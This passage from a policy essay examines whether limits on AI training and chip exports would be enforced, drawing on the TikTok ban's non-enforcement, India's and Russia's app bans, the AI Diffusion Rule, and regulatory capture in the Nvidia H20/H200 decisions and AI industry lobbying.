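A limit on training future AI models would not take away any tool that a hospital or police force already relies on, and the direct losses would fall on a small number of developers and their investors. Wiley similarly observed that the December 2025 listing disrupted the drone market less than its wording suggested, because existing drones stayed on sale.

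The developers' losses could still be enormous, and they would fight the rule. But developers asking for permission to build something would be in a weaker position than thousands of customers about to lose a service they use every day.

A rule of this kind has to define what counts as a new model. The FCC's waiver lets approved drones receive software updates, and an AI law would need a similar exception for security fixes. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and a developer has a permitted model that took 8 × 10^25. The developer then releases five "updates", each using another 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.8 × 10^26, although no single run reached the limit. To cover such cases, the law can count all the training a model has ever had, as California's SB 53 does for later fine-tuning.

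The start date matters as well. With a year's notice, a developer with 100,000 H100s could complete about twelve runs of 10^26 operations. With the FCC's ten days, it could complete none, though a legislature can rarely move that fast and its debates would give developers plenty of warning.

The advantage also shrinks once a model is finished. If the developer starts selling a new model while regulators are still assessing what it can do, customers will already rely on it when regulators decide whether to restrict it. To avoid that, regulators would have to test the model before release.

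## Bans that governments choose not to enforce: apps

A US ban on TikTok, which belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance, took effect in January 2025. Congress had passed the ban by large majorities, the Supreme Court had upheld it, and a handful of companies could carry it out in a day. But President Trump let the app keep running and declined to enforce the ban for a year, until a group of investors took over most of the American business.

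### Unable, late or unwilling

Someone who can still open a banned app can't tell why the ban isn't working. The government may be unable to enforce it, as BIS often is when smugglers use front companies. It may have delayed enforcement, as the FAA did for six months with Remote ID because drone owners couldn't get the parts. Or it may be able to enforce the ban but have chosen not to.

Officials who have decided not to enforce a rule often call the decision a delay, which makes the two easy to confuse. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision about AI chip rules, provides one way to tell them apart. GAO had earlier examined a twelve-month grace period for people with federal student loans. Borrowers still owed their payments, interest still built up, and penalties were due to return on a known date, so only the timing of enforcement had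 changed. The Commerce Department, by contrast, had told its staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule at all and set no date for starting again.

Ordinary discretion is different from both. No agency pursues every breach, but one that concentrates on the worst cases still leaves everyone else at some risk of enforcement, while a promise to pursue nobody removes that risk.

### The law of April 2024

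Congress gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. After that date, the law barred companies from distributing, updating or hosting the app in the United States. Supporters of the law feared that the Chinese government would collect data on Americans or use TikTok's recommendation algorithm to sway public opinion.

The law put no duty on users. It applied to app stores and hosting companies, which are chokepoints because nearly everyone gets apps from Apple or Google. The penalty was up to $5,000 per user, according to the reporter Charlie Savage. About 200 million Americans use TikTok, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News, so a store that supplied half of them could owe

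100 million × $5,000 = $500 billion.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) describes the "qualified divestiture" through which ByteDance could escape the ban. A divestiture qualified only if the President determined that no foreign adversary would still control the app and that the American business would have no "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including any cooperation on the algorithm or agreement to share data.

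The President could extend the deadline once, for 90 days, if there was "evidence of significant progress" toward a sale, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*. He also had to certify to Congress that binding agreements were in place, Net Influencer reports.

TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in December 2024, reasoning that the government had acted to protect free speech from a foreign adversary, Fortune (2024) reported. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. It accepted that the government could act to stop China from collecting Americans' data.

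### A short shutdown and five orders

TikTok went offline in the United States on the evening of 18 January, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. The next day Trump, then president-elect, promised to delay the ban and to protect companies that kept the app running. Service returned after about 14 hours. During those hours the ban had worked almost completely, though officials hadn't inspected or fined anyone.

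Trump then signed five orders telling the Attorney General not to enforce the law.

| Order signed | No enforcement until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

Investors who later sued over the orders count more than 450 days of extensions. They seem to have counted some days twice, because the last two orders overlap. The deal came 368 days after the deadline, still about four times as long as the one extension the law allowed.

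Together, the orders amounted to a decision not to enforce the law unless talks failed, and perhaps not even then, although each had an end date and so looked like a delay. ByteDance also needed Beijing's approval to transfer the algorithm. A deal was close in April 2025, but China held it up after Trump announced new tariffs, so the date the law would take effect became part of a trade negotiation.

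Apple and Google were slower than TikTok to trust the President's word. They returned the app to their stores only on 13 February, after hearing from Attorney General Pam Bondi. Her department also wrote to Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, Akamai, T-Mobile and others. In some of the letters, the department said it was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against the companies for the period the orders covered.

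The companies had good reason to want this in writing. With $500 billion at stake, even a 1% chance of having to pay a tenth of it is an expected cost of $500 million. But the letters may not protect them much. The government can generally seek civil penalties for five years after a breach, so a president who took office in January 2029 could still seek them for any breach in 2025. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, thinks the promises would probably not bind a later administration.

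### May a president suspend a statute?

The Constitution requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". In his first order, Trump said that the law would interfere with his duty to look after national security, according to The Race to the Bottom's *TikTok's Journey to the West*. Bondi wrote in her letters that the President had determined that an "abrupt shutdown" would interfere with his national security and foreign affairs duties, and she concluded that the law was "properly read" not to infringe on his powers in those areas.

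Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has three answers to this. First, the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, and a law about a Chinese-owned app uses that power. Second, the Supreme Court has let a president override a statute on foreign affairs, but the case was a narrow one about which country Jerusalem belonged to, and the Court said that Congress still had substantial powers of its own. Third, courts read exceptions into a law to avoid a constitutional problem only when its wording is unclear. This law contains one specific extension, with conditions, which leaves little room for an unwritten one.

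The administration's practical case is stronger than its legal one. Congress wanted ByteDance to sell, and a sale of some kind did follow. Closing an app that 200 million people use, days before a possible deal, would have caused a lot of disruption for the sake of meeting a deadline. But Congress had foreseen the need for more time and decided how much to allow. If Bondi's reading is right, a president could set aside any trade restriction by saying it complicates diplomacy, and most AI compute rules are trade restrictions.

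No court has ruled on the question. The companies that broke the law benefited from the orders, so it is hard to find anyone with the right to sue. In March 2026 two software engineers who own shares in Alphabet and Meta, TikTok's competitors, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to declare the extensions and the sale unlawful. A former ByteDance employee later joined them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*.

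The government replied that shareholders cannot sue over harm to a company, and that the petitioners had missed a 90-day time limit. It says the last action they could challenge came on 25 September 2025, 161 days before they filed. The petitioners say it came on 22 January 2026, when Trump approved the deal, 42 days before they filed. The case was still open in mid-November 2026.

### Does the joint venture meet the law?

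In January 2026, investors including Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX acquired TikTok's American operations for $14 billion. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the new joint venture, just under the law's limit of 20%.

The argument is mostly about the ban on an operational relationship with ByteDance. The petitioners say ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture, runs the e-commerce and marketing businesses, has a seat on the board and receives combined data about American users. In the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), they call this "the exact thing the TikTok Law was meant to stop". They also allege that Trump turned down a compliant bid worth $6 billion more.

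The House Republican Policy Committee defends the deal in a memo. It says the American venture controls the algorithm's operation, content moderation and the code, while Oracle stores sensitive user data in the United States. Both accounts could be largely true, because a company can operate software that somebody else owns. But the law prohibits "any cooperation" on running the algorithm, and a continuing licence looks a lot like cooperation. The administration's best legal argument may be that Congress left the determination to the President, which gives judges a reason to defer to him.

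An older law, from 2022, bans TikTok from federal employees' work devices if ByteDance or a company it owns develops or provides the app. In July 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice, concluded that the law no longer covered TikTok. It read "owned" as meaning a controlling stake, pointing out that nobody would call an ordinary shareholder the owner of Meta. The following month the White House budget director told agencies that staff could use the app again (Vought (2026), in *Rescission of M-23-13*).

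The opinion's reading of "owned" is a fairly normal way to talk about companies, although Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) ridiculed it. The opinion is weaker on who "developed" the app. The office says ByteDance did not, because the venture is retraining and updating the algorithm, but ByteDance wrote the original. The office relied on a letter from the venture's own lawyer for its facts about the venture.

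### India's ban and Russia's failure with Telegram

India had roughly 200 million TikTok users, about as many as the United States has now, and removed the app within days. On 29 June 2020, two weeks after a deadly border clash with China, the government banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps under a law that lets it block online services for security reasons. Apple and Google took TikTok out of their Indian stores, network operators blocked it, and TikTok stopped serving Indian users. Users could get around the network block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country, but VPNs were less useful once TikTok had withdrawn. The government made the ban permanent in January 2021.

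India used the same chokepoints that the American law relied on, but its government wanted to enforce the ban. Anger at China made the ban popular, and rival video apps were ready to take TikTok's users. A ban on an app with 200 million users can therefore be enforced, though an audience that large makes it politically risky for a politician who has no other reason to go ahead.

Russia had the will, at least to begin with, but didn't control the chokepoints. In April 2018 a Moscow court ordered a block on Telegram, a messaging app, because the company would not give the security service the means to decrypt messages. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, told internet providers to block the numerical addresses of Telegram's servers. It went roughly like this:

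1. Telegram moved its traffic to addresses rented from Amazon and Google, which thousands of other businesses also used.
2. Roskomnadzor blocked those addresses in large groups, more than 15 million at the peak.
3. Telegram sent new addresses to users' phones through the ordinary notification system, and volunteers set up relay servers.
4. Online shops, games and other services that had nothing to do with Telegram stopped working, while Telegram mostly continued.

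Roskomnadzor also asked Apple and Google to remove Telegram from their Russian stores, but neither did. Russian officials kept using the app. In June 2020 the regulator lifted the ban, citing Telegram's willingness to help fight terrorism and extremism.

Russia has since built the control over internet traffic that it lacked. A 2019 law required network operators to install filtering equipment that Roskomnadzor can control centrally and that recognises types of traffic as well as addresses. In 2021 the regulator used it to slow down Twitter, though an early error also slowed unrelated sites whose names contained "t.co", the address of Twitter's link shortener. YouTube became very slow in Russia in 2024, and in August 2025 the regulator restricted voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp.

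Many Russians responded by installing VPNs, especially after the government blocked Instagram in March 2022. The government then targeted the VPNs, and in 2024 Apple removed a number of VPN apps from its Russian store at Roskomnadzor's request. Apple and Google had already removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2021, after officials threatened to prosecute their local staff. A government can therefore enforce a ban through a foreign company if it can prosecute the company's employees. People can still get around the blocks, but doing so takes effort, and a government that only wants to shrink an app's audience can tolerate those who make that effort.

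The supply of AI chips is more like the app stores than like Telegram, because the United States has jurisdiction over Nvidia and chips can't evade a block by changing internet addresses, as Telegram did. So if the government doesn't enforce a rule on new chip sales at all, it is seldom because it lacks the means.

### The AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 to November 2026

The closest AI parallel to the TikTok orders is the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in the last week of the Biden administration. It divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips with hardly any restriction, and countries such as China faced a presumption of denial. Most of the world faced caps on the number of chips, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. A government in the middle tier could double its cap, to as many as 100,000 advanced chips, by aligning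 its export controls and technology security with those of the United States, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The rule also covered some model weights.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Nvidia opposed the rule (Nextgov, *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, 2025), as did several governments in the middle tier. On 13 May, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

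A new administration may reverse its predecessor's policy, and BIS could have repealed the rule by publishing another. It promised to do so but took eighteen months. It sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). During those eighteen months the rule was still law, and exporters had only a press release as assurance that they could ignore it.

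Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the non-enforcement policy was lawful. Agencies must send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and in May 2026 GAO decided that the policy was such a rule. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO replied that the department was "operating as though the rule has been rescinded". Commerce's claim that the policy would have a "significant positive impact" on the market weakened this argument, because it suggested the policy did more than arrange the department's internal work.

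The decision changed little. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the rule remained legally in effect, but GAO cannot make an agency enforce a rule. Congress could have overturned the policy with a resolution, but that would have required Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

BIS removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access. The delay worked against the government's own aims, because applying the rule in May 2025 would probably have closed part of the rental gap eighteen months sooner.

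### The doubt over Chinese subsidiaries

The press release also made it unclear whether an older rule still applied, the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies and their subsidiaries abroad, which BIS meant to keep. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule had merged this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licence requirement. BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement four months later, so exporters who looked up the 2023 requirement found it inside a rule that BIS no longer enforced.

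Suppose a distributor in Singapore had an order for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from a local subsidiary of a Chinese internet company. One lawyer might have said that the 2023 requirement still applied, since BIS had dropped only the new provisions. Another might have said that the requirement now existed only in the text that BIS had promised not to enforce. The distributor could make a large sale if the second lawyer was right.

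An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington on 29 May 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Its author claimed that Chinese companies now faced no restrictions on the most advanced chips. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), in which it said it was still enforcing the 2023 license requirement.

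BIS's legal position is reasonable. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* agrees that the May 2025 announcement suspended only the new requirements, but also describes "industry-wide confusion" and a risk of unintended violations. Administration officials disagreed about whether their policy had opened a gap, according to a Bloomberg report that Tech Times cites. The doubt had lasted just over a year, and nobody has published how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in that time.

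BIS said that "bona fide" data-centre operators need not stop using equipment they already have until further notice, including operators who may have received those chips without a valid licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. But BIS pointed sellers to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig reads as a possible sign of penalties to come. In June BIS added that the guidance also covers servers containing the chips (BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026)).

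A shortage of inspectors doesn't usually cause this kind of confusion, because everyone still knows what the rule is. BIS could have avoided the confusion by adding one sentence to the press release.

### How likely is non-enforcement for AI rules?

The executive branch can relax most chip rules without a bold constitutional theory, because Congress has let it write them. BIS did so easily with the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned at least half of, so that a company on the Entity List couldn't buy through a subsidiary. BIS suspended the rule that November for a year because of trade negotiations with China, according to Miller & Chevalier. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS made both changes by publishing formal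 rules without asking for public comment. This was lawful, and exporters knew which restrictions applied.

A limit set by statute would be harder to abandon, but the TikTok orders show that it might not be much harder. Only the Attorney General could enforce the TikTok law. If Congress also gave competitors or state governments a clear right to sue, a president couldn't stop enforcement with ten letters. But competitors would sometimes sue just to hurt a rival.

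Trade bargaining is a bigger threat to chip rules than it was to the TikTok ban. China wants advanced chips, and an American president can offer to lift any restriction on them. The TikTok ban, the Affiliates Rule and the decisions on the H20 all became linked to talks between the two governments. A rule with no foreign target, such as a duty to test models before release, has less value in a negotiation and should be safer from trade pressure, though not from pressure by American developers.

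Because only a few firms had to comply, the TikTok ban took effect overnight, and the government could undo it with a few letters. When many firms must comply, an informal promise not to enforce a rule is riskier, since each firm has to guess what the promise covers, as chip distributors did after May 2025. Large companies may also obey a rule that nobody is enforcing if the possible penalty is big enough. Apple and Google did so for more than three weeks, until they received their letters.

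Few voters would notice a limit on chip exports or future training, so such a limit would be easier to enforce than a ban on a popular app, but also easier to drop quietly.

Governments can use their discretion to tighten rules as well as loosen them. In 2026 the government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said no review by other agencies was required, and that none took place. Developers can't safely assume that a rule will stay unenforced or that a product will stay lawful.

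The recent record suggests that American rules that hurt China or large chip sellers are likely to go unenforced. BIS published three major rules in 2025 that concerned China's access to chips. It never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements, and it suspended the Affiliates Rule after about six weeks. The third, which requires chip factories to check their customers more carefully, has stayed in force. Three rules are a small sample, and the administration that abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule had inherited it from its opponents. The remote access rule of November 2026 is a better test because this administration wrote it. Its deadline for existing data centres is in February 2027.

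## Regulatory capture and how to tell it from lobbying

Companies hurt by a rule may persuade the government to drop it. Economists and political scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry steers a rule or a regulator toward its own interests and away from the rule's public purpose. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether something like this happened when the US government let Nvidia sell its H20 and H200 chips to China. Capture is hard to prove because governments also relax rules for good reasons, and for bad reasons that have nothing to do with the industry.

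### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, barriers to new competitors, action against substitutes, and help with fixing prices.

Stigler's main worked example was trucking, a substitute for rail freight. In the early 1930s, American railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the states, Stigler found stricter weight limits where the average rail journey was short, which is where trucks competed best, and looser limits where farmers owned many trucks.

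Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". But Stigler did explain why an industry can beat a much larger public. According to ProMarket (2021), he drew on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small groups organise more easily. Suppose a rule costs one chip maker $3 billion and is worth $30 to each of 330 million people, or $9.9 billion in total. The company will spend millions to stop the rule, but very few people will give up an afternoon to defend a $30 benefit.

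### A stricter test

Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They would require three things before calling a policy captured:

1. An account of the public interest that evidence could show to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
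3. Intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A motive for regulatory capture, or a prediction of it, doesn't prove that it happened. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to see things the railways' way. The letter shows only what Olney expected, though writers have quoted it ever since as proof of capture.

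The test is very demanding. The Civil Aeronautics Board has probably come closer to passing it than any other American case. Stigler said the board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since 1938, yet Carpenter and Moss think that even there proof of cause "remains elusive". They accept that their test may miss some real capture, but consider false accusations the more common mistake.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong if it would be better to scrap the rule or replace it entirely. The kind at issue with Nvidia is what they call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets a rule weakened or left unenforced, rather than obtaining one that keeps out competitors.

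### Lobbying, expertise, corruption and changes of policy

Suppose a chip maker tells BIS that an export threshold is too low, and BIS raises it. The company was lobbying, which is legal and may or may not have affected the decision. BIS may also have needed the company's engineers to explain how the chip performs, and their advice may have been right. Relying on them becomes dangerous when nobody at BIS can check what they say.

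It is corruption if an official raises the threshold in return for money or a job, even if the new threshold is a good one. But capture doesn't require a bribe. Officials who spend years talking mainly to chip makers may come to share their assumptions, which Carpenter and Moss's book calls cultural capture.

Or a new government may have won an election promising freer trade and would have raised the threshold whatever the company said. That is an ordinary change of policy from which the company happened to benefit.

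### The H20 and H200 decisions

YAC News' *Trump approved Nvidia China chip sales after intelligence warning* (2026) lists most of the relevant events in order. YAC News is a small outlet, and the article links to the underlying filings. The table adds the bargaining over the H200, which Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang described to Congress in December 2026.

| Date | Government | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Considers banning H20 sales | Huang argues against a ban at a donors' dinner at Trump's club, Mar-a-Lago |
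| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Announces plans with its partners for up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the US |
| July 2025 | Reverses the restriction | Huang meets Trump at the White House |
| August 2025 | Begins issuing H20 licences | Agrees to pay the government 15% of the revenue |
| October 2025 | | Commits $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom |
| December 2025 | Trump approves H200 sales | Agrees to a 25% share, after Huang bargained with Trump |
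| January 2026 | BIS allows case-by-case approval of the H200 | |

The April 2025 restriction is evidence against capture. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made his case to the President in person and lost, and the company recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. If Nvidia did capture the policy, it did so in the three months after the restriction.

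**The public interest.** The result depends heavily on what the chip controls are for. BIS said in 2022 that it wanted to limit China's access to advanced chips. Nvidia instead argues that selling China less powerful chips protects national security by discouraging China from developing its own and keeping it dependent on American ones. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has largely persuaded Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of this, according to the Axios report *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026).

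Trump seems to have had a third purpose, raising revenue. According to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026), Huang testified that Trump saw the H200 sales as an "opportunity for the United States" and first asked for 50% of the proceeds. Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%. Revenue benefits the public, but it's a poor guide to export policy because it would justify selling almost anything at a high enough price.

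If the policy is meant to limit China's computing power, it has clearly moved away from that goal. IST cites estimates that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, and that the January rule could let Chinese buyers buy just under a million H200s.

If the purpose is to keep China dependent on American chips, the same decision might have served the public, but early evidence suggests the policy is not having that effect. IST concluded in February 2026 that the policy did not appear to be altering China's effort to replace American chips. Beijing was reportedly making some companies buy a minimum of Chinese chips before they could import foreign ones.

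The government kept much of the restriction. A White House spokesman defended the H200 sales by distinguishing licensed exports to vetted customers from smuggled chips sold to unknown buyers. Morgan Lewis describes conditions that Nvidia would hardly have chosen, such as requiring exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. Nvidia's best chips also remained off limits. So even if the other premises hold, this was probably weak capture, because the remaining controls hold back a lot of computing power.

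There is plenty of evidence that Nvidia tried to change the policy. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million through the Semiconductor Industry Association. Teter also told Congress about Nvidia's efforts to negotiate export conditions with officials. Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* reports that the Republican chairmen of two House committees said Teter's interview raised questions about Nvidia helping Chinese companies such as Alibaba negotiate the security conditions for the H200.

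There is much less evidence that these efforts caused the decisions. The timing is weak evidence, because if a chief executive saw the president every month, every decision would follow a meeting by a month or less. The decisions on the H20 also became linked to trade talks with China, which could explain the reversal without Nvidia's influence. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, got the same 15% terms, so the policy wasn't simply a favour to one company, though AMD wanted it too.

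Internal papers showing what BIS staff recommended could resolve much of this, but none are public. If staff had already recommended lifting the H20 restriction before Huang's meeting in July 2025, Nvidia's influence would look small. It would look large if they had opposed lifting it and a paper written after the meeting repeated Nvidia's argument.

The ballroom donation raises a separate question of corruption, as do the Nvidia shares worth up to $1 million that Trump's accounts bought a week before the January rule. YAC News found no agreement connecting either to the decisions, and no official has alleged one. Nvidia said the donation was independent of its business interests, and Trump's representatives said independent managers chose the shares.

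Some of the accusations against Huang would not be capture even if true. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) covers Nvidia's contacts with the US government about Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation. Asked whether Huang had wanted those contacts as a favour to a former Megaspeed executive, Teter said one "must consider the possibility". If so, they would have been a private favour that may well have gone against Nvidia's interests.

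On the public evidence, Nvidia's lobbying probably influenced the H20 and H200 decisions, but nobody has shown that it caused an appreciable part of the change. The dispute is also about whether Nvidia is right about dependence. If it is, Nvidia gave the government good advice that happened to be profitable. If it's wrong, the decisions could still be capture even if Trump and Lutnick sincerely believed the argument, because an industry can capture a policy by convincing officials of something false.

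### An agency that promotes and restricts

BIS describes its purpose as advancing "national security, foreign policy, and economic objectives", partly by promoting American leadership in technology. These aims are usually compatible, but they conflicted over sales of the H200. An official who approves a sale can truthfully say that it serves part of the bureau's mission, so having several aims makes capture easier to achieve and harder to prove.

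The revenue share could also be worth a lot to the government. If Nvidia delivered all of the roughly 580,000 H200s that the administration is said to have approved, at an assumed $30,000 each, the sales would come to $17.4 billion and the government's 25% to about $4.35 billion. That is more than 13 times the penalties BIS imposed in 2025. (The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects its share as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing.)

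The remote access rule of November 2026 shows how other parts of a government can respond when one department does not act. Caputo and Curi, who interviewed six people briefed on the discussions or present for them, report that Trump approved action against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips in May, August and November 2026. Each time, Commerce failed to act. At the meeting on 5 November, the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary, the Secretary of State and the US Trade Representative supported controls, and only Lutnick opposed them. A Commerce spokesperson denied that the Treasury Secretary had confronted Lutnick.

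Ten days later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule and said it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

Lutnick reportedly objected that the controls would "start a trade war with China". Right or wrong, this is a foreign policy argument that he could have made if Nvidia had never hired a lobbyist, so it doesn't establish that Nvidia had captured Commerce. The episode does show that control of one agency isn't enough to block a rule when the president's other advisers disagree and are willing to draft it themselves.

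Those advisers also had industry support. Trump called Elon Musk, who backed the controls. Musk's company xAI competes with Chinese developers, so he had a commercial interest in restricting them, and his motives warrant as much scrutiny as Nvidia's.

### Encryption and drones

The software industry fought the encryption controls of the 1990s and largely won. Opponents of the controls helped pay for the survey of foreign encryption products, which shows the kind of intent and action Carpenter and Moss look for. But the public arguably benefited, because ordinary people got more secure software. If so, the case fails the second premise. An intelligence official who lost access to foreign messages might disagree, so a test for capture has to start with an account of the public interest.

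Capture can also make a rule stricter. American drone manufacturers lobbied for restrictions on Chinese drones, which outsell theirs, much as the railways of the 1930s gained from limits on trucks.

The restrictions had a public purpose, which was security. But they covered new drones from allied countries while exempting many assembled in the United States, which looks like a shift toward the domestic industry. Again, the cause is unproven, because members of Congress had their own reasons to be tough on China and might have voted the same way if America had no drone industry.

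### How AI companies influence policy

Researchers have studied how AI companies try to influence policy more than what those efforts achieve. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The table shows the number of interviews in which experts identified each channel of influence.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
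| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasised some goals. These figures only show what the experts worry about, so a channel that 15 named could still be less effective than one that seven named.

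*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry's influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* mentions former policymakers who went to work for AI companies, large political donations, and officials who owned shares in companies they regulated. These are good reasons for suspicion because they show motive and opportunity, but Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture also requires evidence that each one changed a policy.

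*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information, and found little sign of it. If companies did this, their written comments on proposed rules should contain more technical information than anyone else's. The study extracted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, and those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

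This is useful evidence about public comments, but companies with better access may not need them. Huang negotiated with Trump directly, and the H20 reversal was a licensing decision with no public comment period. Counting citations also can't show which comments officials acted on. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

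### Anthropic's draft bill and the 2026 midterms

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

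Companies often draft legislation, and Anthropic knows things about its models that few congressional staff do. But it also had an interest in what the rules said, since it would be one of the companies regulated. A high legal standard for blocking a model protects developers about to release one. Overriding state laws can spare developers from conflicting requirements, but it can also remove the strictest requirements.

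The draft was an attempt to influence policy, but it hasn't changed any policy, so it can't yet count as capture. The leak also let critics read the text while it was still a draft, and the company backed down on one provision within days or weeks. That could not have happened if the same wording had first appeared in the middle of a thousand-page defence bill.

Campaign money is easier to see, but its effects are just as hard to measure. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms while groups favouring AI safety did well. This is evidence against the idea that the industry can simply buy a Congress. But spending can still affect legislation in a way election results wouldn't show, if a legislator drops a bill to avoid becoming the next target.

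### Does concentration make capture more likely?

The small number of chip suppliers makes compute easier to regulate, but it is also a reason to expect capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where a few firms hold most of the resources, technology changes fast, and the industry knows much more than its regulator. All three conditions apply to AI chips. Nvidia has little need to build a coalition, and its chief executive can bargain with the President on his own.

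Concentration also has advantages for the public. Journalists and congressional committees can follow one company's meetings and donations far more easily than those of a thousand. Large firms with opposing interests may also check each other, as Musk and Huang did in November 2026, but that protection disappears whenever the firms agree. Nvidia and its biggest American customers might disagree about sales to China and still unite against a cap on training, which would reduce Nvidia's orders and stop its customers from building their next models.

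Concentration probably makes capture more likely, especially for rules that every large firm dislikes. That isn't a good reason to give up on regulating compute, because a rule on millions of users, though harder to capture, might be impossible to enforce, as with encryption.

### Which safeguards would have helped?

The January 2026 rule already uses independent laboratories to test chips before shipment, which should catch a company that misstates a chip's speed. The laboratories could not have prevented capture of the H200 decision itself, because they check whether a chip is below the threshold but have no say in setting it. Outside evaluators of AI models would have the same limitation. They would also need protection from the companies they assess, since an evaluator that depends on a developer for access or income has a reason to be lenient.

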